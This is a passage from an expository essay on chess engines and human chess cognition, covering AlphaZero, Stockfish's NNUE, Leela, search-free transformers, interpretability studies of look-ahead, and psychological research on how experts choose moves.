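The objection about hardware is harder to settle, because Stockfish could not use TPUs and AlphaZero's network would have run very slowly on ordinary processors. Counting positions also understates how much computation AlphaZero used. According to Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, running AlphaZero's network once takes 1.77 billion arithmetic operations. At 60,000 positions a second, that is about 106 trillion operations a second. To do as much arithmetic at its own speed, Stockfish would have had to spend nearly 1.8 million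 operations on every position, far more than any handwritten evaluation uses. AlphaZero won while searching a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, but it used more computation.

Silver and colleagues called AlphaZero's selective search "arguably a more humanlike approach", and traced the idea to Shannon. A chart in the announcement *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) puts the amount of search per decision at hundreds of moves for a grandmaster, tens of thousands for AlphaZero and tens of millions for a conventional program. But AlphaZero examines tens of thousands of positions in about a second, and more than three million in a minute. Its search is closer to a grandmaster's than Stockfish's is, but the gap is still huge.

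AlphaZero's style of play also struck people as familiar. It would give up pieces for an advantage that emerged only much later, and the grandmaster Matthew Sadler saw in its games a "very human sense of consistent purpose". Kasparov, who had compared Deep Blue to an alarm clock, was pleased that AlphaZero played dynamically, as he had. These impressions came from people who had read the games and knew what had produced them, and they don't show that the program chose its moves as Kasparov did.

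### Stockfish gets a network

AlphaZero never entered a public tournament, but volunteers rebuilt it from the published description as an open-source program called Leela Chess Zero. In the final of a tournament that began in March 2020, Leela beat Stockfish by 106 points to 94, according to Chess.com's report *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* (2020). Leela won 19 of the 200 games, Stockfish won 7, and the other 174 were draws.

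Stockfish 11, released in January 2020, still used a handwritten evaluation, but according to the Stockfish blog it was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. In August 2020 the project added a neural network to evaluate positions but kept alpha-beta search.

People had combined alpha-beta search with learned evaluations before. Silver and colleagues list several such programs, one of which, DeepChess, reached the level of a strong grandmaster. None could compete with the best handwritten programs, because each evaluation took too long and slowed the search. The new network, called NNUE for "efficiently updatable neural network", was fast enough. The idea came from computer shogi.

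The network is fast because the program doesn't have to recalculate the whole first layer after most moves. That layer adds up a list of numbers for each piece on its square, and nearly all the pieces stay where they are when a player moves. If a knight goes from g1 to f3, the program subtracts the list for a knight on g1 and adds the list for a knight on f3. Some moves, particularly by the king, require more work. Because the later layers are also small, the program can evaluate millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor.

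Computer Chess Index (2026) lists ratings for successive versions of Stockfish at three speeds of play. Between version 11 and version 12, the first with the neural network, the rating rose by 168 points in the fastest games, 105 in slower ones and 90 in the slowest. Version 11 had gained between 29 and 61 points over its predecessor. The larger gains in faster games would be expected if better evaluation of positions matters most when there is little time to search. However, version 12 also included other changes, and draws are more common in slow games, which narrows rating differences.

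Stockfish later dropped its handwritten evaluation altogether. According to the 2021 announcement of Stockfish 14, a collaboration with the team behind its rival Leela was one of two major steps towards more accurate evaluation. Leela has moved from AlphaZero's type of network to transformers, but it still searches the way AlphaZero did.

By 2026 Stockfish was ahead again. It beat Leela 57.5–42.5 in the final of TCEC's Season 28, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*. AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish by almost exactly the same percentage in 2018, but the margins aren't strictly comparable because TCEC chooses unbalanced openings to produce more decisive games. Leela missed the next final, where Stockfish beat Reckless, another program that combines alpha-beta search with a small network, 59–41. It was Stockfish's twelfth title in a row,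 according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela had lost the six finals before that to Stockfish, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100 in each, according to Blass (2026) in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, a forum discussion.

According to the Stockfish project, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware. That is about four times Deep Blue's average speed in the 1997 match. Version 19, released later in 2026, is up to 44 points stronger, and the project says it has a redesigned network.

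AlphaZero's approach to evaluation has held up, but its approach to search has held up only in part. Learned evaluation replaced handwritten evaluation in nearly all the strongest programs. The concern that minimax would magnify a network's errors was not decisive, since a small network inside a very fast alpha-beta search now beats a large network inside a selective one. The best chess program in the world is a hybrid of this kind. It examines more positions than AlphaZero did, and in that respect it is less like a human player.

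Leela's bigger networks still recognise some things that Stockfish has trouble calculating. Monroe and Chalmers, who trained networks for Leela, describe a game in which Leela escaped from a lost position by building a fortress, an arrangement that the stronger side can't break into. Their largest network gave a 76% chance of a draw without looking ahead and assigned 93% of its move probability to the only move that held the draw. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated its advantage at +7, which normally means a certain win. Its evaluation continued to indicate a win for more than 100 moves. The researchers picked this example to show their network at its best, and Stockfish wins the matches overall.

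### What the network learned

AlphaZero was trained without human games, so its network can be used to test whether the concepts people use in chess are unique to people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for these concepts in the network. One of the researchers was Kramnik, the former world champion who lost to Deep Fritz.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" starts with concepts that a computer can calculate for any position, such as whether the player has both bishops or how safe the king is. Many came from Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation. For each concept, the researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the concept from a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer of the network. They fitted most of the probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. If a probe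 works in a trained network but not in an untrained one, training has made that information easy to read off.

Many human concepts passed this test. In many cases the probes did poorly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved rapidly. Most of the improvement came in the first half of the network's 20 layers.

AlphaZero learned the number and value of the pieces first, then mobility and king safety, an order a chess teacher would recognise. The relative values it gave the pieces settled close to those in beginners' books. Between roughly 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, it adopted many standard opening moves. Kramnik came to a similar conclusion after studying games between successive versions, before he saw the other results. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps valued the pieces only crudely. That version lost all 100 games to the version at 32,000 steps. After that, most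 of the improvement was in king safety.

But AlphaZero's opening play developed quite differently from ours. Nearly all the earliest recorded human games begin by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and players added alternatives over centuries. AlphaZero started with all 20 legal first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Separate training runs also produced different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a major opening, two runs gave about 90% of the probability to one reply, and two others gave it to a different reply. Grandmasters consider both replies equally good.

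A probe can show that the network contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. McGrath and colleagues could partly predict AlphaZero's evaluations from human concepts, which suggests that some of these concepts affect its play, but much of what they found in the later layers remains unexplained. The overlap between AlphaZero's concepts and ours is probably due more to chess itself than to any likeness between the network and a brain. For example, the rules make a queen worth more than a knight to any player trying to win. This suggests that a general AI built differently from us may still arrive at many of our ideas when it faces the same problem.

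AlphaZero may also arrive at ideas that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such ideas and teach them to people. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. Any pattern of network activity that was consistently stronger along the preferred line was a candidate concept.

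The researchers then filtered the candidate concepts in two stages. They first tested whether each concept could be taught, by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and then checking that version on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

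The pupils were four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts, all without being given a description of those concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
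| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of Black's king, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move mattered because White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. That sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn has moved, but loses if it hasn't.

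The study is suggestive, but it tested only four grandmasters and counted a puzzle as solved when a player's answer matched AlphaZero's. The puzzles used before and after the lessons may have differed in difficulty. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the lessons may have primed the players to look for odd moves. A second group of grandmasters, trained on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games, would have helped rule that out. The researchers did make that comparison with a weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned more from the concept puzzles than from random positions.

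### Exchanging training for search

AlphaZero can get stronger by training for longer or by searching more before each move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one can replace a given amount of the other. Jones used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Its simple rules and adjustable board size made it possible to train about 200 AlphaZero-style players with little compute.

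Over the range where players were improving, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three.

Jones then took players trained on a 9 × 9 board and varied the number of positions they searched per move from 1 to 512. With ten times the training, a player could search about a fifteenth as many positions and remain equally strong. At that rate, a player that needs 300 positions per move would need only 20 after ten times the training, and one or two after a hundred times. Training happens once, while search is repeated at every move, so the extra training saves computation overall if the program plays a lot.

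The result surprised Jones. He had expected computation during play to help much more than the same amount of computation in training, because search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to improve the network across every position that might arise.

The figure of 15 comes from one small game and one family of programs, so it can't be assumed to hold for chess without measurement. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to Jones's data and accurately predicted how the strength of a player with fixed training would continue to change as its search grew. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and Pentago and found that strength grew with training compute at similar rates in both games.

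The second paper calculates training compute by multiplying the number of training steps by the new positions needed for each step, the simulations per move and the computation needed to run the network once. It leaves out the computation used to adjust the weights, because generating the games takes far more. Nearly all of AlphaZero's training computation therefore goes to search, carried out in advance on millions of practice positions, and the network's weights store what that search found. In Jones's experiment, more training can replace search during play until the search has shrunk to a single position and the network has to choose a move on its own.

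## Neural networks that play chess without searching

AlphaZero and today's Stockfish both combine a trained network with search, so their results don't show how well a network could play alone. Testing that requires making the network choose moves without any search.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to play chess without searching by having them imitate Stockfish 16, a program that does search. They ran Stockfish on positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess, giving it 50 milliseconds per legal move to estimate the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion move values, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The team released the positions and values as a dataset called ChessBench.

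The team then trained transformers of three sizes, the largest with 270 million weights. The network takes in a position and one legal move, and estimates the probability that the player's winning chances fall in each of 128 bands between 0 and 100%. The move's score is the average of the bands, weighted by probability. If the network splits its probability equally between bands around 60% and 70%, the move scores 65%. The program scores every legal move this way and plays the one with the highest score. It runs the network about 30 times a turn, once for each legal move, but never calculates the opponent's possible replies.

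*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) compared training on bands with training on a single number. Using bands, and spreading each target over the neighbouring ones, narrowed the performance gap between the largest network and Stockfish by 70%.

### Why memory cannot explain the result

The largest network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, finding every move of each solution. Memorising Stockfish's answers could account for very few of these, because Ruoss and colleagues found that only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training. In 1,000 new games, 14.7% of the positions had, mostly from the first few moves. The network also has only one weight for every 57 move values in the training data, so it has little capacity to store them individually.

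So the network had learned something about chess that carries over to new positions, though perhaps not to very unfamiliar ones. In Fischer random chess, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The smallest network, with 9 million weights, was rated 2054 at ordinary chess on Lichess but only 1539 at this variant. Ruoss and colleagues did not report the same test for the largest network, which might have done better.

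### What search still adds

Ruoss and colleagues measured playing strength with a tournament of 400 games between each pair of players. The table includes a value network without search, which evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move that leads to the best one.

| Player | Search during play | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's value network | None | 1992 |
| Largest transformer | None | 2299 |
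| Leela's value network | None | 2418 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations a move | 2470 |
| Stockfish 16, the transformer's teacher | 50 milliseconds for each legal move | 2711 |
| Leela | 400 simulations a move | 2858 |

Search raised Leela's rating by 440 points and AlphaZero's by 478. Under the Elo formula, a 440-point lead gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−1.1)), or about 0.93 per game, so Leela with search should score about 93 points in 100 games against its value network alone. The transformer was rated 412 points below Stockfish, its teacher, and should score eight or nine points in 100 games against it.

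These figures probably understate how much search helps, because AlphaZero ran 400 simulations in less than a hundredth of a second in its 2018 match. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a network that rated 1,658 when it played its first choice and 3,251 when it ran 100,000 searches a move. The gains shrink as search increases, with the last tenfold increase adding only 137 points.

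Playing without search also doesn't necessarily save much computation. By Monroe and Chalmers' figures, the largest transformer runs only a few times per move but needs about 427 billion arithmetic operations to choose one. Running AlphaZero's much smaller network 400 times takes about 708 billion, and with that much search AlphaZero was rated 171 points higher than the transformer.

### One player, two ratings

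The same transformer had a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 when it played only people, and 2299 when it played mostly other programs. (In blitz, each player has only a few minutes for the whole game.) Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for the difference, which may all be partly right.

One is that people on Lichess rarely play programs, so the two groups are close to being separate pools, with ratings that aren't comparable.

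Another is that people resign when they are losing badly, while programs play on. This helped the transformer because it was bad at finishing games. The training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, however long it took, so the network rated a mate in three moves no higher than a mate in five. It could switch between winning plans until it made a mistake. The researchers dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them scored above 99%. Stockfish searches, so the network had some help from search in positions it had practically won.

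The third explanation is tactical mistakes. Strong human players who reviewed the games found that most losses to programs came from a single blunder, which a program spots immediately by calculation but a person with little time may miss. This explanation matters most here because search is good at catching such blunders.

Ruoss and colleagues describe play at a rating of 2895 as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" because online ratings are well above in-person tournament ratings and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. Outside online blitz and games between programs, they found only a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. Their caution seems justified, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov under tournament conditions and no network without search has played a comparable match.

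### Leela's networks without search

Leela's developers were also building transformers, which they designed around the chessboard. The DeepMind network reads a position as a line of text, which puts some squares far apart even though a bishop can move between them. Leela's transformers treat each of the 64 squares as one item and learn how the squares relate to each other. In 2024, Monroe and Chalmers reported that one of these transformers reached a rating of 2347 by playing the move its policy network ranked highest. It used about a thirtieth of the computation that the DeepMind network used.

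A later version relates squares more flexibly, in a way that changes with the position. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that it rated 2374 when it played its first choice and 2466 when it evaluated the position after every legal move. With search, Leela was more than 100 points stronger using this network than using an older one. Leela won three of TCEC's shorter tournaments with networks of this kind, beating Stockfish in the final of one.

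Both groups fixed the DeepMind transformer's rating at 2299, so their scales are roughly comparable. On that basis, the best of these networks without search was rated 2466, almost 400 points below an older version of Leela using 400 simulations.

Long forced wins show how these networks differ from programs that search. Miłosz and colleagues gave the 2374-rated network positions with a forced checkmate and required it to find every move. It solved 99.9% of mates in one, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. A search can continue until it finds the mate or runs out of time, whereas a network has a fixed number of layers. It isn't clear that adding layers would solve this. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a small network and kept the number of weights constant, performance stopped improving at around 16 layers.

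A network can also improve at puzzles while getting weaker at full games. Miłosz and colleagues trained one copy of the network on puzzles alone. It solved 96.8% of a large test set, up from 93.9%, but its playing strength fell by 258 points.

### Looking ahead inside the network

A network that plays without searching through future positions might still work out future moves within its layers, so removing the program's search might not remove all of its look-ahead.

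In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues investigated whether one of Leela's policy networks, a 15-layer transformer, looks ahead to future moves. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not, since simple rules of thumb were less likely to be enough to solve those.

In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. What the network has calculated about h4 should matter a great deal to its choice of the knight move if it has worked out the mate, but hardly at all if it rates the move highly only because it resembles other good knight moves.

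This can be tested because the network keeps a separate list of numbers for each square and updates all the lists at every layer. The researchers spoiled the solution with a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then reran it on the original, replacing the numbers for one square at one layer with those from the altered version.

Replacing the numbers for the square where White's second move would land had an unusually large effect. At layer 10, the average effect was enough to cut a 50% probability of the correct first move to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, which were bound to matter. The average effect for that square would have cut the same 50% probability only to about 37%.

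They also found a connection that carries information from the destination of White's second move back to the destination of the first. Its strength is one of about 1.5 million such numbers. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting that one number to zero was enough to bring a probability of 50% down to 18% or lower. They then trained a probe to predict White's second move from the network's numbers, and it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

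These tests are more convincing than a probe alone, because changing the numbers changed the network's choice. But they cover only difficult puzzles that the network had solved. Jenner and colleagues also followed only the best line in each puzzle, and did not test whether the network compares that line with others, which they would call search.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined how far ahead the same network represents moves and whether it represents more than one line. A probe found traces of moves as far as the seventh ply, though at that distance it was only somewhat better than a probe trained on a network with random weights. In puzzles with an alternative line, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other, so it seems to represent more than one possibility. The strength of the evidence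 depended heavily on the type of puzzle, for instance on whether the opponent captures the piece that has just moved.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tries to follow the whole calculation of a newer Leela network. The researchers approximated each layer with a large set of simpler parts, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. One feature, for example, is active on squares that an enemy rook defends. They switched off features one by one and recorded how much the probability of each candidate move changed. The features with the most influence on a move form its pathway.

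For the network's two top-rated moves in a position, the lists of the 100 most influential features had on average only 7% of their combined features in common. The overlap fell to 1.6% when the network rated one move much higher than the other. The network therefore processes candidate moves largely in parallel. Its design encourages this, because the last step calculates a move's score from the squares where the move starts and ends. But separate features don't show that the network searches a game tree, which would mean following each candidate through the possible replies and comparing the results.

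Lin and colleagues traced in detail how the network's calculation went wrong in one position, where White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. They attributed the low initial probability to features concerned with defence, which gave too much weight to the protection that the g2 pawn provides. Even the most basic search would have found the mate by trying the move and checking that Black has no legal reply.

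Such a lapse is rare, given that the same network solved 99.9% of the mates in one that Miłosz and colleagues tried. But in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found something similar in 8,648 harder puzzles. They took the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied and read off the move it would have chosen had it stopped after each layer. In these puzzles, the network ranked the right move first at some layer but preferred a different move by the end. The signs of look-ahead were still there. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers shifted the network towards safer moves.

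To test that explanation, Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the numbers near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Favoring safety is probably sensible most of the time, and the last layer as a whole makes the network much stronger, since its rating in their tournament dropped from 2268 to 1670 without that layer.

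All these studies concern Leela's networks, and none fully explains how those networks choose a move. But they suggest that such a network does more than recognize patterns. It appears to look a few moves ahead in some positions, though unlike a search program, it may not use the result when choosing a move.

### Dispensable, or paid for in advance?

One could conclude from this that search is dispensable. The DeepMind transformer beat most people at blitz with almost no search during play, and Ruoss and colleagues argue that large transformers can approximate algorithms in general, including complicated ones for planning. If good judgment can replace calculation in chess, which people once saw as a game of calculation, it might do so elsewhere.

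The alternative is that these networks still depend on search, done in advance to produce their training data. The DeepMind network learned from analysis that amounted to 24 years of Stockfish's computing time. Leela's networks, like AlphaZero's, learned from games in which the program searched before every move. Monroe and Chalmers used 500 million such games of about 200 positions each, with a search of 600 positions per move, for a total of about 60 trillion positions searched.

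The training experiments favour this second view. Monroe and colleagues found that networks of the same design became almost equally strong whether they learned from games played by an older type of network or by their own type. They took this to mean that the strength of the searching player matters far more than the kind of network inside it.

Miłosz and colleagues came closer to a direct test by removing search from the training. They let the 2374-rated network play against itself without search and learn from the results. The best version gained only about 17 points, give or take 8, and some of that was probably luck because it was the best of many. There were good reasons to expect an improvement, since a move that a searching program likes may be a poor choice for a player who can't calculate the follow-up, and a player without search also gets into different positions. The training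 lasted only 2,000 steps, so more might have helped. The network had also already learned from search before the experiment began.

The evidence that search is unnecessary would be stronger if a network reached the same level after starting from random weights and learning without a teacher that searches. None of these experiments tested this. Learning from human games would not quite settle the question either, because the players were also looking ahead.

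Searching in advance can still be very worthwhile, because Stockfish had to label the positions only once and anyone can now copy the network and use it for any number of games. But Ruoss and colleagues point out that their method needs a strong source of answers and is unlikely to do much better than that source. In chess, search provides the answers. On a problem that no person or program can yet solve, a network would have no answers to learn from, and a machine would have to find the first good ones some other way. AlphaZero found them in chess by searching, which the game's exact rules made possible.

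## How human players choose a move, and how programs differ

Kasparov was level with Deep Blue until the last game of their 1997 match, though he must have examined far fewer positions. Either he searched much more selectively, as Dennett thought, or he relied mostly on something other than search, as McDermott's imaginary grandmaster relied on remembered positions. Psychologists' experiments since the 1940s show that both explanations are partly right.

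### What a master sees in five seconds

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players a position and had them think aloud while they chose a move. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) reports that he found hardly any difference in how deeply or widely world-class players and merely strong players searched. But the best players turned to the promising moves much sooner. De Groot wrote that Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood more of a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

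De Groot also tested how much players took in at a glance. He let them look briefly at a position with 22 pieces, removed the pieces and asked the players to put them back. According to *A Chess-Position Memory Test (from Adriaan de Groot)* (2009), Euwe placed all 22 correctly, de Groot himself 21, an expert 16 and an average player nine. These scores come from only four people, but many later studies found the same pattern.

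Matuschak's reading notes, *Chase and Simon*, describe a second test in which the pieces stood on random squares. Masters could no longer reconstruct the board, so their advantage depended on the position making sense. This counts against the idea that strong players simply have better memories.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) investigated what masters were remembering. They studied only three players, ranging from a master to a novice. In one task, each player copied a position that stayed in view, and they noted when the player glanced back at it. In the other, each player rebuilt a position from memory after seeing it for five seconds, and they timed the pauses between pieces. A pause of more than about two seconds suggested that the player had finished one group of pieces and was recalling the next. The master's groups were larger than the other players'.

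Chase and Simon called these groups chunks. In their theory, a master's short-term memory holds about seven items, like anyone else's, but each item can be a familiar group of pieces instead of a single piece. Seven groups of three or four pieces would cover de Groot's whole position. Long-term memory also links some chunks to moves that tend to work when those chunks appear, so recognising a chunk can suggest a move. In AlphaZero, a policy network similarly suggests moves.

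Estimates of how many chunks a grandmaster needs range from 10,000 to 300,000. They are rough because they come from computer simulations of the recall test. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* describes an experiment in which even beginners recalled more pieces from real positions than from random ones.

Later experiments complicated the theory in two ways. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) found that stronger players recall more of even random positions. Chunks can explain this, because someone who knows a huge number of patterns will find a few of them by chance on almost any board. The other problem was that chunks of at most five or six pieces were too small to explain how experts could remember several positions shown briefly one after another. Those positions should have exceeded the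 capacity of a memory that holds only seven chunks.

In Gobet and Simon's template theory, frequently used chunks grow into templates, which have a fixed core and slots for details that vary. For example, a template for a familiar opening might fix the pawns and the castled king and leave a slot for the square of one bishop.

This knowledge is quite specialised. Chassy and Gobet describe a study by Bilalić and colleagues, who gave players positions from openings they used and openings they did not. Players did worse outside their own openings by about one standard deviation of skill, or 200 Elo points, so a grandmaster would perform like a master.

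Masters also learn many moves by rote. Chassy and Gobet took 76,562 tournament games from 2008 and found where a player first left the known opening lines in each. Stronger players followed those lines for longer. Chassy and Gobet combined this result with an assumption about how many alternatives each position offers, and estimated that masters know about 100,000 opening moves. They call this knowledge "compiled search" because other people worked the moves out over decades and a player only has to memorise them. A network trained on Stockfish's analysis similarly benefits from earlier search.

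### Strong players also look further ahead

De Groot's finding about search has held up less well than his finding about memory. The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that de Groot had mostly compared grandmasters with candidate masters, who are far above the average player. Studies that included weaker players found that stronger players searched more. In some experiments, though, grandmasters and international masters searched much less than ordinary masters.

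The choice of position probably explains much of the disagreement. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić, 2025) attributes de Groot's failure to find a difference between stronger and weaker players to his use of a single, fairly simple position. When Campitelli and Gobet had earlier given players very complex positions and plenty of time to think, the stronger players searched deeper and considered more positions, and some of the numbers were ten times those in previous studies. In one experiment a grandmaster looked as many as 40 plies ahead, and must have considered few alternatives along the way.

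Experts seem to rely mainly on recognising patterns in simple positions or when short of time, and to calculate in complicated ones. They also combine the two by imagining a move, recognising patterns in the resulting position, and using those patterns to choose the next move to imagine. AlphaZero's search has the same general form, with a neural network suggesting which moves to examine.

Chess is so complicated that it is hard to measure how far ahead a player is looking. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore used a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. Few people have played it before, so researchers can watch expertise develop.

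Researchers could not observe planning directly, so they built a model that scores positions with simple features and searches a tree of future moves. They then estimated how deeply it had to search to account for each player's choices. In an earlier version of the work, van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021) report also checking the model against response times and eye movements, which makes the estimates more believable than a fit to moves alone would. Players planned further ahead as they improved. Other researchers later represented expert play with a version of the model that searches about five plies.

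The result can't be applied directly to chess. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, describes the game used in it as relatively simple, and a simple game probably has fewer patterns worth memorising. But the study shows that practice can increase how far ahead people look, which de Groot's experiment had given little reason to expect.

### Does better abstraction mean less search?

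The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has argued that good human chess players understand what kind of position they are in and don't search very much. "The better one is at abstraction, the less search one has to do," Mitchell wrote in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024), which discusses a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had solved about half of a sample of these puzzles by getting a language model to write about 5,000 short programs for each one, then revising the most promising. Mitchell doubted that this method involved any abstraction and compared it with computer chess.

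There is good evidence that training can replace some of the search needed to reach a given standard of play. In Jones's experiments with Hex, better-trained programs needed much less search to reach the same strength. Networks that play chess without search are an extreme case.

Strong players may search less than weak ones in easy positions, but they search more in hard ones, and their better judgment seems to make this possible. SciTechDaily reports that in a study of a four-in-a-row game, improved planning came from recognising patterns faster and more accurately.

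Better judgment can help a player look further ahead by reducing the number of moves to consider. A player who has to consider three moves at every ply must follow 81 lines to look four plies ahead. One who can safely narrow the choice to two moves can look six plies ahead by following only 64 lines.

Searching deeper can also help a program whose judgment stays the same. Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation*, built a chess program that keeps only the three most promising positions at each step of its search. With the same network, its estimated rating rose from 2115 when it looked two plies ahead to 2593 at six plies. Good abstraction reduces the search needed for a given result, but more search can still improve that result.

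### When people stop to think

If people can search only a little, it matters which positions they search. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) used 12.5 million Lichess games, containing 519 million moves, to examine whether players thought longer in positions where thinking would help more.

To measure the benefit of thinking, the researchers ran Stockfish on each position twice, looking one ply ahead and then 15. They took the move that each search preferred and used the deeper search to estimate the chance of winning after it. The benefit is the difference between the two chances. For example, if the shallow search takes a pawn, which leaves a 40% chance of winning, and the deeper search finds a defensive move that leaves 75%, the benefit is 0.35. If both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero.

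Players spent longer on moves where the benefit was greater, at every speed of play. In ten-minute games, the average move took about 6.7 seconds longer when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games the difference was about 0.67 seconds, the same share of the starting time. The relationship was modestly stronger among higher-rated players.

A player can't know in advance what thinking will reveal, so the researchers also calculated the expected benefit of thinking, which is high when several moves seem about equally good and their values are uncertain. This predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. People thought longer in uncertain-looking positions even when their first idea was right.

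Thinking time measures search only indirectly, since a player may spend ten seconds looking further ahead or just hesitating. Stockfish's one-ply choice is only a stand-in for a person's first impression, but Russek and colleagues got similar results with other stand-ins, including a network trained to imitate weaker players.

Chess programs such as Stockfish also save time on easy moves, so judging when to think is not unique to people. But people have much less computation to allocate.

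### Playing a game for the first time

Experts' judgment draws on thousands of hours of practice. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied people without that practice. Its 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants, were variants of tic-tac-toe that changed the size and shape of the board, how many pieces a player places in a turn, or whether completing a line wins or loses. Over 1,000 people took part in four experiments.

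The researchers compared people with a model they call the Intuitive Gamer, which looks one move ahead. It scores each legal move by how much it advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's, then picks a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely to be chosen. To judge whether a game is fair, the model plays a handful of games against itself this way and counts the results. Playing about six games reproduced the spread of people's answers.

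In one experiment, 238 people read the rules of games and, without playing them, estimated the chances of a win or a draw. The model accounted for 81% of the variation in their average judgments, and no model could have done much better because of random disagreement between people. A version that searched about five plies deep and used more sophisticated scoring accounted for 65%, and one that moved at random accounted for 47%. People's estimates were also reasonably accurate for the 78 games whose correct result the researchers could work out.

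Another 302 people then played some of the games against each other, playing each game once, and made 9,892 moves. The one-move model explained the moves better than any other single model in 37 of 41 games. It did less well in tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and in some games where completing a line loses. Late in a game, when fewer moves remained, versions that looked further ahead did about as well as the one-move model.

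These games all involved placing pieces in lines, and adults have seen such games before, so the participants had some relevant experience. Collins and colleagues leave open how shallowly people would search in their first attempts at something like chess. Still, people played sensibly in their first game, whereas AlphaZero begins with random moves each time it learns a new game. Together with the four-in-a-row study, the results suggest that people start with a shallow search that takes little computation and deepen it as they gain experience.

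### Positions, practice and mistakes

Hamara and colleagues write that Kasparov examined about five positions a second. The table shows how many positions he, AlphaZero and Deep Blue would each examine in three minutes, using that figure for Kasparov, AlphaZero's speed in its 2018 match and Deep Blue's average speed in 1997.

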